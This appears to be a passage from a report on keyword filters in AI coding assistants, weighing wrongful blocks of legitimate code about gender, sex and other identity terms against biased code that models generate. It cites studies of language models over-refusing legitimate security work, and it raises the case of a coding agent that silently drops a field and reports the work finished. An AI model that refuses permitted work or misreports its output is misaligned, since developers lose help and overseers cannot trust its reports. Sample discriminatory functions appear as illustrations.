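The second sentence contains all of the first but condemns the hatred. A tool that only searches for the words "I hate women" will wrongly flag the second, and a tool that never flags anything will miss the first. The developer needs to test both sentences to tell which mistake the tool makes.

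If the developer replaced every slur with a milder substitute such as "BADWORD", the test would measure how the tool reacts to a word that abusive users don't write. The test also needs the names of the groups, because a tool may handle insults to women well and insults to disabled people badly. If a coding assistant dropped "disabled people" from the list above, the program would run six tests instead of eight and report no error. The developer might then release the tool without testing it on abuse of disabled people.

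Someone could use a published file of hateful sentences to harass people or to train a model to produce more of them. HateCheck adds little to this risk, because abusers need little help to write "I hate women", and the dataset's value comes mostly from its labels and carefully matched pairs. Large collections of realistic threats and tools that generate new abuse in bulk are riskier.

### When auditing and discriminating look alike

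The code below selects applicants whose test score reaches a cutoff, with a higher cutoff for women:

```python
cutoff = {"male": 60, "female": 75}
applicants["selected"] = (
    applicants["score"] >= applicants["sex"].map(cutoff)
)
```

The second program contains the same three strings as the first audit ("sex", "male" and "female"), so a filter based on a word list would block both programs or neither.

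A person who reads the code can see that the audit uses sex to group decisions the company has already made, while this program uses sex to make the decisions. A good classifier or language model could probably detect that difference too. But the difference isn't enough to determine whether a program is acceptable. The code for the kidney formula needs to look up different numbers for men and women, and it does so in almost the same way as this program.

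An employer trying to correct discrimination can still break the law. Suppose the company in the first example lowers the cutoff for women until 30 of them pass, so that both groups have a selection rate of 0.60. Fairlearn includes a tool that can choose different thresholds for different groups in this way, but US law has barred employers since 1991 from using different cutoffs by sex or race on employment tests. A developer could therefore use the same fairness library for a lawful audit and an unlawful correction.

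An honest audit can also lead to discrimination without any change to the code. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas told NPR that some companies had used workforce data to decide whom to interview, hire or promote, and had paid managers to meet diversity targets. Lucas considers a decision unlawful if race or sex even partly motivates it. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove. Both could be right, since a manager who sees a ratio of 0.70 might drop an unnecessary rule about career gaps or might start rejecting men. The code that calculated the ratio would be the same in either case, and a coding assistant would have no information about what the manager did next.

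## Who bears the cost of wrongful blocks

An identity-term filter will probably interrupt developers of hospital, school or census software more often than developers of stock-control software. It is harder to establish whether these interruptions also harm the patients, pupils and residents whose data the software holds.

### Measuring a disparate burden

A disparate burden is a cost of wrongful blocks that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. The simplest way to look for one is to compare the wrongful-block rates for two kinds of work:

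burden ratio = wrongful-block rate for work A / wrongful-block rate for work B

A ratio of 1 means that the filter wrongly blocks both kinds equally often. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Kind of work | Legitimate requests | Wrongful blocks | Wrongful-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Warehouse stock | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The hospital developers' block rate (8%) is 8 times the warehouse developers' (1%), although the warehouse developers had more blocks in total. The time lost to each block also matters. If a hospital developer loses two minutes per block and a warehouse developer loses ten seconds, the average loss per request is 9.6 seconds for the hospital developer and 0.1 seconds for the warehouse developer. The hospital developer loses 96 times as much, but still under ten seconds per request, so a large ratio doesn't prove that the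 burden is serious.

Researchers have measured a similar difference in computer security, where defenders need much of the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The language models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others, a burden ratio of 2.7. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about making systems more secure and none about analyzing logs. A ratio between those two tasks would require dividing by zero, so the difference in percentage points is also worth reporting.

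These figures come from models released in 2024, and they count vague answers as refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2 percent implies that only about 120 requests contained the sensitive words. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals well from a numerical representation of the whole request, but little better than chance from sensitive words and claims of permission alone. Students who said they had permission met more refusals. Adding a comment to explain why a hospital needs a "gender" field might therefore not help a developer.

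Wrongful blocks can affect both the developers who lose help and the people whose records or services the software handles. The two groups may have little in common. For example, a developer who has never had trouble with their own medical records may be writing the fields for a transgender patient's records.

A code filter usually has no information about who the developer is, although a developer with the surname Gay could conceivably trigger one by signing a file. Describing the developer to a language model does sometimes change its output, but the direction of the effect varies. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, adding a demographic description lowered the share of correct programs from Google's Gemini by an average of 1.54 percentage points but improved the results of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for every persona.

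Disparate burden is also different from disparate impact, the legal idea behind the four-fifths rule. Writing hospital software isn't a protected attribute, and dropping a "gender" column doesn't reject anyone for a job. The rule's arithmetic doesn't transfer well either. In the invented example, 92 percent of the patient-record requests and 99 percent of the warehouse requests get through. The ratio is 0.93, which would pass the four-fifths rule even though patient-record requests are blocked eight times as often.

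### What a word list removed from the web

The best measurement of how unevenly a word list can work comes from C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a huge collection of English web pages from April 2019 that companies use to train language models. Its creators discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, which includes slurs and pornographic terms but also "sex". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete, a purpose similar to that of Copilot's list.

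*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list to find out what this step had removed. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8 percent), but these contained 21 percent of the text, so they were on average more than three times as long as the rest. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and so does a long file of code.

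The removal rates differed greatly between varieties of English.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Dodge and colleagues couldn't know who had written each page, so they used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity in the places the tweets came from. The model estimated how likely each page was to belong to each variety, and they chose the likeliest. It may be less reliable on web pages than on tweets, and it identifies a way of writing, not the writer's race.

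Most of the pages the list removed were in White-aligned English, although it removed a much larger share of the pages in African American English. White-aligned English made up 97.8 percent of the pages left in C4, and African American English made up only 0.07 percent. These shares imply that the list removed roughly 24 million pages in White-aligned English and 185,000 in African American English.

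These rates count all removed pages, including some that really were pornographic or hateful. To get an idea of how many were, Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, religion, video games or baby care. The remaining 69 percent included some hate speech, but the list clearly removed a lot of ordinary text.

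They also searched for 22 patterns of identity terms, such as "woman" or "women", and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal. The measure, pointwise mutual information, can be written like this:

PMI = log(removal rate for pages with the term / removal rate for all pages)

A positive value means the list removed pages with the term more often than average. The values were highest for words about sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "heterosexual". They were lower for words about race and ethnicity.

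The researchers then read samples of 50 removed pages. Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22 percent were neither offensive nor sexual, and for "gay" the figure was 36 percent. With samples this small, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. Most of the pages contained the kind of material the list was supposed to catch. But several were about same-sex marriage or relationships, and the filter probably removed them because "same-sex", the ordinary term for the subject, contains the listed word "sex".

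A later test suggests that the same list also affects women more than men. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the list to web pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of named people it removed. It removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. For people from former colonies, or from minorities with origins there, it removed 3 percent of mentions of women and 1.6 percent of mentions of men.

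Part of this gap reflects what the pages were about. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in removed sentences, though it wasn't among their five most common occupations overall. The study also covers only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The results also depend on the filter, because when Stranisci and Hardmeier used one that kept pages resembling Wikipedia articles, it removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women.

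### Uneven filtering without a word list

A filter can treat groups differently even if nobody gave it a word list or trained it to find offensive text. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a filter that keeps the 30 percent of image-caption pairs that match best, as estimated by OpenAI's CLIP model. They ran it on 12.8 million pairs and searched the captions for the same identity terms that Dodge and colleagues used. The filter rejected captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity terms.

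The filter also widened some existing gaps, an effect the researchers call exclusion amplification. In a sample of about 11,000 images with one face, Amazon's face-analysis software labelled 42 percent more faces as male than as female. After filtering, the difference was 64 percent.

Hong and colleagues warn that they haven't shown identity caused the exclusions. Images of one group may come from websites with better captions, and a filter would then select more of them for that reason. The software used to infer people's gender from their faces also makes mistakes.

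None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for Copilot. Its filters use different rules, and a page of several hundred words has many more chances to match a list than a single suggestion does. African American English and White-aligned English also differ much less in Python than on a web page, because the programming language determines most of the wording. The effects differ too, since a developer can type the missing line, while someone whose page is removed from training data may never find out.

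The words on a filter's list are still more common in some subjects than in others. Pages about same-sex marriage contain "sex" more often than pages about gardening do, and patient records contain it more often than stock records do.

### From blocked code to affected people

The argument that these blocks harm particular groups has four premises:

1. Filters block code about some groups more often than other code.
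2. The code they block often serves those groups.
3. Losing the assistant's help makes the software more expensive or worse.
4. The groups themselves feel the loss.

A filter that blocks "sex" and "man" affects software about everyone, because almost every personnel file records whether someone is a man or a woman. This is a problem for the claim that filters single out certain groups. Copilot's 2021 list may have worked this way. According to TechRecipe, a technology site that retold the NYU research, the list included "man", "boy", "woman" and "girl", as well as "race", "ethnicity", "gay", "lesbian", "transgender" and "immigration". This secondhand account names only about 20 of the words on the list, and "gender" and "sex" aren't among them. If the account is right, though, the list mainly affected software about people in general.

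The objection is weaker for words that name a minority, because software often has a field for the minority and none for the majority. The Canadian table in the R user's test had a column for immigrants but not for people born in Canada. Even a filter that is equally likely to block every identity term will interrupt work on detailed records more often. If it blocks each term independently with a probability of 5 percent, a customer table with one such term has a 5 percent chance of at least one block, while a patient schema with twelve has a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²). Patients for whom a single M or F is misleading most need the detailed schema.

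The burden may also differ between countries. The fashion developer who complained in *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects* called the idea of banned words "an American bias". A list based on what is controversial in the United States could hinder developers in countries where the same words are not.

It is less certain that code naming a group serves that group. One person in the online discussions of Copilot's behaviour worked at a hospital that was trying to make its old and new systems store sex and gender identity the same way, to improve patients' care. That work clearly serves the people it names. But an advertiser might record the same information only to sell them things, and the program that sets a higher cutoff for women works against them. Another participant didn't want any software to be able to distinguish transgender people from others, because they considered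 the risk of harm extremely high. Someone who thinks that could see a block as a benefit.

A program can also help a group without naming it. An app that plans routes for wheelchair users might contain "ramp_width" and "step_height" but never "disabled". Nobody seems to have counted how much of the code with identity terms serves the people it names. Researchers could estimate this by having people read a random sample of public projects.

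Developers can type a blocked field by hand, and for a single field this is a convincing reply to the claim that blocks are a burden. Twelve interruptions of ten seconds add up to two minutes, which hardly matters in a project that takes months. Suggestions can also be wrong, so a developer who writes a field without one may think harder about it and produce something better.

But someone has to notice the gap before they can fill it by hand, and an agent may not notice it. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, while a security agent could fail silently and report that it has finished. A coding agent could do the same after leaving a category out of a form.

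A group's name can also make code worse without causing a refusal. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike told DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, who its code was for, though the customer was irrelevant to the programming tasks. The code had security flaws in 19 percent of cases when the instructions named no customer, and in 27.2 percent when they said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

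CrowdStrike used another language model to judge the flaws, and it was right in 91 percent of the 85 cases that a person checked. The company suspects that training on Chinese political rules had side effects on the code, but it couldn't confirm this. The result shows that a sensitive word can lead to a program that looks complete but isn't safe, a problem nobody can fix by typing in a missing field. It doesn't show that Copilot writes worse code about transgender people.

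The harm from a wrongful block may never reach the people in the records. The employer pays for the developer's extra time, and testing can catch a missing category before anyone uses the form. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 requests about patient records. Developers change the schema after 20 of these blocks, and their colleagues catch 15 of the changes. That leaves five flawed designs, or one for every 200 blocks. The rate is low, but one bad field in a hospital's database can affect thousands of patients, and poor sex and gender fields can lead to missed screening or the wrong reference range for a blood test.

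The case that wrongful blocks cause harm is therefore strongest for developers. If a filter blocks identity terms, developers whose software deals with people will almost certainly lose more help than those who write, for example, warehouse software. Harm to the groups named in the software is plausible, especially for patients whose details don't fit a simplified schema. However, this harm is undocumented, and it depends on a developer or agent making a change that nobody corrects.

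### A study that would measure the burden

Researchers could test the claim about uneven blocking by running the substitution test on matched pairs of coding tasks. They would need several kinds of pairs, because each kind is used to test something different.

| First version | Second version | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| `gender` | `height` | A burden on software that records this trait |
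| `gay` | `straight` | A burden on one group compared with another |
| `immigrant_percent` | `graduate_percent` | A burden on statistics about a group |
| `sex` | `reference_range_group` | A reaction to the word, not the field's purpose |

People who don't know the results should confirm that each task is legitimate. Some versions should have the term in the existing code, and others should leave it for the assistant to write. The researchers should use the finished product, with public-code matches allowed, and run the versions in random order so that a bad connection doesn't affect only one of them.

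For each attempt, they would record whether the assistant completed the code, stopped just before the term, refused, produced nothing or finished the program without the field. Keeping these results separate matters because a test that only checks whether the code runs would miss a dropped field.

The study would have to be fairly large. If an assistant failed on 5 percent of tasks with an identity term and 2 percent without, the researchers would need about 600 independent attempts of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They could write 200 tasks, phrase the instructions for each in three ways, and run every version five times with each of ten terms, for a total of 30,000 attempts. CrowdStrike made almost the same number of attempts with each model it tested, using 50 tasks, 121 descriptions of the customer and five repeats. But repeats of one task aren't independent,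 so they can't replace a wide range of tasks.

The results also need a check against chance. When Eren and colleagues compared programs written under different personas, the persona's country at first seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 comparisons. They then shuffled the results within each task 1,000 times, which broke any link with country, and measured how much variation remained. In the typical comparison, the real variation was no larger than the shuffled variation. Each country had fewer results than each gender or occupation, so its average varied more by chance.

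They also found that variation between gender personas was hard to separate from variation in wording, and recommend combining every identity with every phrasing and repeating each prompt. A study of filters should vary the wording around the identity term in the same way. Testing synonyms such as "gay" and "homosexual" would also be useful. If only one is blocked, the filter is probably reacting to the word, and if both are blocked, it may be reacting to the subject.

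This experiment would measure the wrongful-block rates and the burden ratio, but not how the blocks affect developers' work. To study that, researchers could ask developers to build a small patient database and randomly assign half of them an assistant that withholds suggestions containing identity terms. They could then compare how long each group took, how many fields people renamed or left out, and how many mistakes a colleague missed in review. They wouldn't need GitHub's cooperation, because an editor extension could hide those suggestions instead.

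## What blocking identity terms is meant to prevent

Wrongful blocks would be easier to accept if the filter prevented something worse. Blocking identity terms could bring four benefits:

- Developers see fewer slurs.
- Generated code contains fewer stereotyped defaults, such as a form that offers only "male" and "female".
- Fewer programs discriminate against people.
- The company that sells the assistant suffers less embarrassment.

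### Slurs and embarrassment

A model can pick up slurs from its training data or from the code it reads. If it repeats one, a developer from the insulted group has to see it at work, and a colleague who accepts a long suggestion without reading it closely may put the slur into the company's product. A filter that blocks slurs but allows words like "gender" and "immigrant" can prevent much of this with little disruption to legitimate work, because few programs other than moderation tools need to contain slurs.

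Fear of embarrassment gives companies a reason to block more than slurs. Dolan-Gavitt, who decoded the 2021 list, didn't think regulation had pushed companies into filtering, though he thought they might hope to avoid future regulation. He said altruism might also play a part, but added, in remarks that NYU reproduces, that nobody wants to be the subject of "the next viral thread about AI gone awry". That is an outsider's interpretation, and GitHub says its filters are meant to reduce harmful or inappropriate output and discourage misuse.

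*Mining Cultural Structure From Copilot* raises a similar suspicion that GitHub blocked prompts about a user's gender to stop people from testing Copilot for cultural assumptions. The blogger got the idea for the test from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who pointed out that a form with only "male" and "female" makes people choose one, perhaps because a young programmer never considered other options.

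If a company's main motive is avoiding embarrassment, it will probably block too much, because a screenshot of Copilot writing a racist function could reach millions of people, while a missing suggestion gives users nothing to screenshot. A filter built for this reason can still be useful, since a racist function is embarrassing mainly because it could hurt someone.

### Code that treats people unequally

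The most serious harm comes from code that makes decisions about people. Suppose a developer at a bank asks for a function that sets credit limits, and the assistant suggests this:

```python
def credit_limit(applicant):
    limit = 0.3 * applicant["income"]
    if applicant["sex"] == "female":
        limit = 0.8 * limit
    return limit
```

A man who earns $40,000 gets a limit of $12,000, and a woman with the same income gets $9,600. The bank's software would lower the limit for every woman who applied until someone noticed. An output filter that reacts to "sex" would cut the suggestion off in the third line. The developer could then replace the unfinished line with `return limit`, so that the function treats men and women alike.

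Researchers have repeatedly found that language models write code like this. How often they do so depends heavily on the request.

*Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first study of the problem, tested InCoder, CodeGen and Codex, which powered Copilot at the time. Each prompt contained two complete functions, which picked out bad cars and delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. InCoder completed this example with code that selected Hispanic people. A classifier trained on human labels classified 83 percent of Codex's answers as biased, compared with 63 percent for the largest CodeGen model and 33 percent for the larger version of InCoder. Codex's rate was no lower when the adjective was a compliment, such as "superb".

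These prompts nearly require a prejudiced completion, because a model that follows the pattern has to name a group. Hardly anyone would write such a line in real software. The results are good evidence that Codex would comply with a bigoted request, but they show little about what it would suggest to a developer who hadn't made one.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, criticised the prompts as unrealistic and used plain instructions instead. They asked five models, including GPT-4, to write functions for 334 tasks about income, employability and health insurance, with a list of attributes the models could use, including protected ones. They then ran each function on pairs of imaginary people who differed in one attribute and counted the function as biased if the result changed. GPT-4, for example, wrote a function that rated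 people between 30 and 50 as more employable.

A developer who tries several times is more likely to get at least one biased function. GPT-4 Turbo wrote code that depended on age in 52 percent of tasks when it had one attempt, and did so at least once in 84 percent of tasks when it had five. The study's overall totals are harder to interpret because it also treated education and occupation as protected, and employers often have good reason to consider someone's education.

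*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark with more neutral prompts. In each of its 343 tasks, a model completes a function for a class called `Person`. The class has fields for gender and religion alongside relevant ones such as degree subject, and the instructions don't mention the protected fields. When asked to select people suitable for journalism, one model required `self.gender != 'transgender'`. The four models tested were fairly old, though: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, CodeLlama and Google's codechat-bison.

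Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, tested how much a prompt's instructions affect bias. They asked GPT-4o for functions that assess credit risk. Some prompts told the model to use every field in the data, and others let it choose the essential ones. They ran the functions on data about 1,000 people and counted a function as biased by sex if changing people's sex in the data altered the result for more than a tenth of them.

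| Study and task | Instructions about protected attributes | Code that depended on sex or gender |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, all tasks | May use any attribute listed | 13–49%, depending on the model |
| Rabbi and colleagues, all tasks | None, but the class has a gender field | 5–21%, depending on the model |
| Chen and colleagues, credit | Must use every field | 62% |
| Chen and colleagues, credit | Choose the essential fields | 21% |
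| Chen and colleagues, income | Choose the essential fields | 78% |

The three teams used different tests, so small differences between their results mean little. But the two credit results come from the same model and data, and letting GPT-4o choose which fields to use cut the share of biased functions by two-thirds. Much of the bias in the first credit test therefore came from the instruction to use every field.

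The 78 percent comes from the income task, which was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Men earn more on average, so a function that considers sex might make better predictions. Considering sex becomes unfair when, for example, a lender uses the prediction to decide who gets a loan.

### A protected attribute in a list

Many programs that make decisions about people contain no explicit rule about women or any other group. The developer chooses some fields, and the program learns from past cases how to use them. The important line might look like this:

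```python
features = ["income", "savings", "sex"]
```

*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning programs with ordinary if-statements. It tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven datasets about subjects such as credit, crime and insurance. The prompts listed protected attributes but did not require the models to use them. On average, a given protected attribute appeared in about 88 percent of the machine-learning programs, compared with about 59 percent of the if-statements.

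The models used only some of the fields they were given. Bui and colleagues had included some useless ones, such as each person's favourite colour and favourite prime number. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, used 89 percent of the protected attributes but only 11 percent of the useless fields.

These percentages measure how often the code uses an attribute, which doesn't establish whether the finished program treats people unequally. If a bank's past decisions were harsher on women, a program trained on them could well learn to treat women more harshly too. A reviewer could also overlook "sex" in a list of 20 fields more easily than a rule that lowers women's credit limits. A filter would catch the word equally well in both places, which is an advantage over a tired reviewer.

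Newer models that reason before they answer can still write biased code. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine openly available models tasks about hiring, college admissions and medical treatment. The prompts listed protected attributes and didn't mention fairness. With reasoning, the average share of biased programs fell from 64 to 40 percent.

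The results varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved from 56 to 7 percent, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got slightly worse. Some of Qwen3-32B's improvement may come from broken code, because its code quality score fell from 0.83 to 0.47, and a function that fails before it finishes scoring applicants can't favour any of them. In one case, a model's reasoning included a warning about bias, but its code still gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

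Asking a model to be fair doesn't reliably prevent bias either. When Rabbi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to think step by step and ensure fairness, the share of biased programs rose from 61 to 73 percent. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a simple request to avoid bias helped, but 36 percent of GPT-4's functions were still biased. These results strengthen the case for a filter outside the model, which doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

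### Discrimination without an identity term

A program can discriminate without naming anyone. The bank could replace the rule about women with one about addresses:

```python
if applicant["postcode"] in high_risk_areas:
    limit = 0.8 * limit
```

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes how a bank could adopt such a rule by accident. Its system, trained on 20 years of loan records, learns that people in one postcode often fail to repay. The data contain nothing about skin colour, but if most people in that postcode have the same racial origin, refusing them loans harms that group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of a minority's applicants live in the listed areas and 10 percent of other applicants do. The rule then lowers the limit for minority applicants at six times the rate for other applicants.

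First names can stand in for sex in the same way, and so can career gaps, as in the earlier hiring example. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) calls this proxy bias, and uses that category only for code that doesn't refer explicitly to a protected attribute. An identity-term filter would therefore miss almost every example of it.

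It is less clear how often coding models use stand-ins by themselves. Bui and colleagues mention postcodes as a risk but didn't measure it. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three models on the same symptoms with different ZIP codes. Gemini Flash responded to the income level a ZIP code suggested, even in areas that aren't nationally famous. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini responded to the patient's social status only when the prompt stated it. A coding model with the same associations could presumably turn them into a rule, with no identity term to reveal it.

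The filter would also miss some of the most common kinds of bias that appear openly in the code. Du and colleagues found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, had become fairly good at avoiding gender and race bias when writing functions. The models were more biased by age in hiring and by family background in college admissions, where most gave higher scores to applicants with wealthy parents or a parent with a PhD. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's income functions depended on age in 99 percent of cases and on marital status in 93 percent, but never on race.

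Adding "age" and "income" to a word list would be impractical. A substring filter would find "age" in "page", "image" and "message", and even a whole-word filter would block many customer tables. A credit program also needs income data to work.

A filter also does little against people who discriminate on purpose. The rule that lowers women's credit limits is two lines long, and anyone can type it in less than a minute. A filter could only delay them about as much as it delays a developer writing a pay-gap report.

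### Defaults that nobody asked for

The case for filtering is strongest when the developer doesn't intend to discriminate. Someone who asks for a credit function may never have thought of using the applicant's sex as a factor, but may accept a suggestion that does because the rest of it looks sensible. If the filter removes the suggestion, they will probably write the function without that factor.

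There is some evidence that people keep what an AI system gives them. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, watched 20 people build personal websites with ChatGPT. Half of them first spent seven minutes sketching on paper. Of the ten who didn't, seven kept the layout from ChatGPT's first answer. Three people never mentioned colours, and all three kept the blue and white that ChatGPT chose. The study was small and the choices were harmless, so people might look harder at a rule about credit. But Copilot's safeguards rely partly on people checking what they are given. GitHub expects developers to review each suggestion and to take particular care with decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare.

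The same researchers also generated 800 websites with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to look for stereotypes, using prompts that differed only in the customer's first name and age. Entezami and Endres examined 120 of the personal websites closely, including 15 by DeepSeek for each combination of age group and gender. DeepSeek listed woodworking as a skill on all 15 sites for older men, and knitting or crochet on all 15 for older women. It listed web development for 14 of the 15 young men, but for only three of the 15 young women. Both models used pink and purple only for women.

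An identity-term filter would have caught none of this, because neither "Susan" nor "woodworking" is an identity term. It could work against stereotyped defaults that name groups, such as this list of options for a form:

```python
gender_options = ["male", "female"]
```

If Copilot suggests nothing here, the developer has to think about which options the form needs, but they may well type the same two because those are the most familiar. The filter would also block a better suggestion that added "nonbinary" or let people leave the question blank, so it could preserve the default it was supposed to prevent. The filter helps only if Copilot's suggestions are worse than what developers write without them.

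The credit function is a more promising case for blocking because the fair version is also the simpler one. Suppose 1,000 developers ask for such a function and 21 percent of the answers depend on sex, as in the credit test where GPT-4o chose its own fields. If developers notice and remove the rule in two-thirds of those 210 biased suggestions, 70 biased programs remain. If a filter had blocked all 210 and two of the developers had then written a similar rule by hand, the filter would have prevented 68 biased programs. This would be a substantial benefit, especially if some of those programs were later used to assess thousands of people.

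Only the 21 percent comes from a study, and that study tested GPT-4o without Copilot's filters. The other numbers are invented. None of the research on biased code described here compares a coding assistant with its filter on and off, and GitHub describes its safety tests for inline suggestions without giving their results. These sources therefore don't show how much harm an identity-term filter prevents in a coding tool. GitHub could measure this by running an existing set of tasks, such as the 343 by Rabbi and colleagues, through Copilot with and without the filter and counting the biased programs.

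## Blanket blocking compared with narrower designs

An identity-term filter removes legitimate suggestions as well as biased programs, so the number of biased programs it prevents is not enough to decide whether it is worth having. A little algebra gives the point at which a company loses too many useful suggestions for each harm the filter stops.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an assistant writes *N* suggestions that contain identity terms, and a share *p* of them is harmful. A blanket filter, which blocks them all, stops *pN* harmful suggestions and loses (1 − *p*)*N* legitimate ones. If one harm costs *H* and one lost suggestion costs *L*, blocking pays only when:

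*pN* × *H* > (1 − *p*)*N* × *L*

Dividing both sides by *pN* × *L* gives the break-even rule:

*H* / *L* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

*N* drops out, so the answer doesn't depend on how many suggestions the assistant writes.

If 0.1 percent of 100,000 suggestions are harmful (both figures are invented), the blanket filter stops 100 harmful suggestions and blocks 99,900 legitimate ones, or 999 for each harmful one. The filter is justified only if letting one harmful suggestion through is worse than losing 999 legitimate ones.

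A narrower filter might catch 80 percent of the harmful suggestions and wrongly block 1 percent of the legitimate ones, again with invented figures. It would stop 80 of the 100 harmful suggestions and block 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, or about 12 for each harmful suggestion stopped. The blanket filter would also stop the remaining 20 harmful suggestions, but it would block another 98,901 legitimate ones, or about 4,945 for each. If a company can build the narrower filter, the blanket filter is the better choice only when letting one harmful suggestion through is worse than losing about 4,945 legitimate ones.

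The table shows how these numbers change with the share of harmful suggestions.

| Harmful share | Blanket filter: lost per harm stopped | Narrower filter: lost per harm stopped | Switching to blanket: lost per extra harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 125 | 49,495 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 12 | 4,945 |
| 1% | 99 | 1.2 | 490 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.01 | 5 |

Nobody seems to have published what share of a coding assistant's suggestions containing identity terms are harmful, and the share must differ between tasks. Almost every "sex" field in a patient schema is legitimate, but in a function that sets credit limits, a line that uses sex may be more likely to be harmful than not. Suppose 100,000 suggestions contain identity terms and 100 of them are harmful, with 10,000 of the suggestions and 90 of the harmful ones in credit and hiring programs, and the rest in record-keeping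 programs. Blocking identity terms would then block about 110 legitimate suggestions for each harmful one in the credit and hiring programs, and 8,999 in the record-keeping programs.

The severity of the harm matters as much as its frequency. If a developer loses ten seconds for each missing suggestion, 999 of them add up to a little under three hours. Preventing a slur that someone would notice and delete hardly justifies taking that much of other people's time, but preventing a rule that lowers the credit limits of thousands of women justifies taking far more. Even a blanket filter could therefore be better than none. It could also be better than the narrower filter, even though developers lose nearly 14 hours for each additional harmful suggestion it stops, if those suggestions include rules like this one.

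But many harmful suggestions would never have done any damage, because developers would have rejected them. If developers would have rejected two-thirds of them, the blanket filter prevents about 33 harms instead of 100, and it blocks about 3,000 suggestions for each harm prevented. Ten seconds also understates the harm of a block that leads someone to drop a field from a hospital's database, and overstates the harm of blocking a suggestion the developer would have ignored.

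The rule also adds up everyone's gains and losses, which can hide who is harmed. Suppose a filter prevents harm to women equivalent to 5,000 lost suggestions, but makes transgender patients' records worse, a harm equivalent to 3,000. The net gain is 2,000, even though removing the credit rule did nothing for the transgender patients. A small group's losses may barely change the total even when each person loses a lot. A company should count the harms prevented and the wrongful-block rate separately for each group.

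### What each design catches and breaks

A company can narrow a filter by changing the words it blocks, the text it checks, what happens after a match, or who controls the settings.

| Design | What it catches | What it breaks | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all identity terms | Openly biased rules | Most software about people | Very low |
| Block slurs only | Slurs | Moderation tools and their tests | Very low |
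| Check output only | Harm visible in the new code | New lines with blocked words | One check instead of two |
| Classifier that reads surrounding code | Most harm, if it works as well on code as on conversation | Some harmless code | A model has to read each suggestion |
| Warning instead of a block | Harm that the developer recognizes | Very little | Developers' attention |
| Explained block with an override | Careless harm, but little deliberate harm | A few seconds' work per mistake | Time for overrides and any review |
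| Settings controlled by the customer | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | Setup and testing |

Word lists have some advantages. Looking up a word takes almost no time, while Microsoft estimates that its guardrails, the filters around its models, add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check text. A word list also gives the same result for the same line every time. If the company publishes the list, any developer can check in seconds whether "gender" is on it. GitHub gave up this last advantage in 2021 by storing its list as hashes.

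There is some evidence that people value these qualities. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) studied 37 social media users without technical training as they built personal filters by writing rules, labelling examples and instructing a language model. Labelling examples took less mental effort, but written rules gave people more control and made the filter more transparent. Rules were also easiest when people wanted to block a specific topic.

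A list that contains only slurs keeps these advantages and interrupts little legitimate work, but it would do nothing about a biased credit rule.

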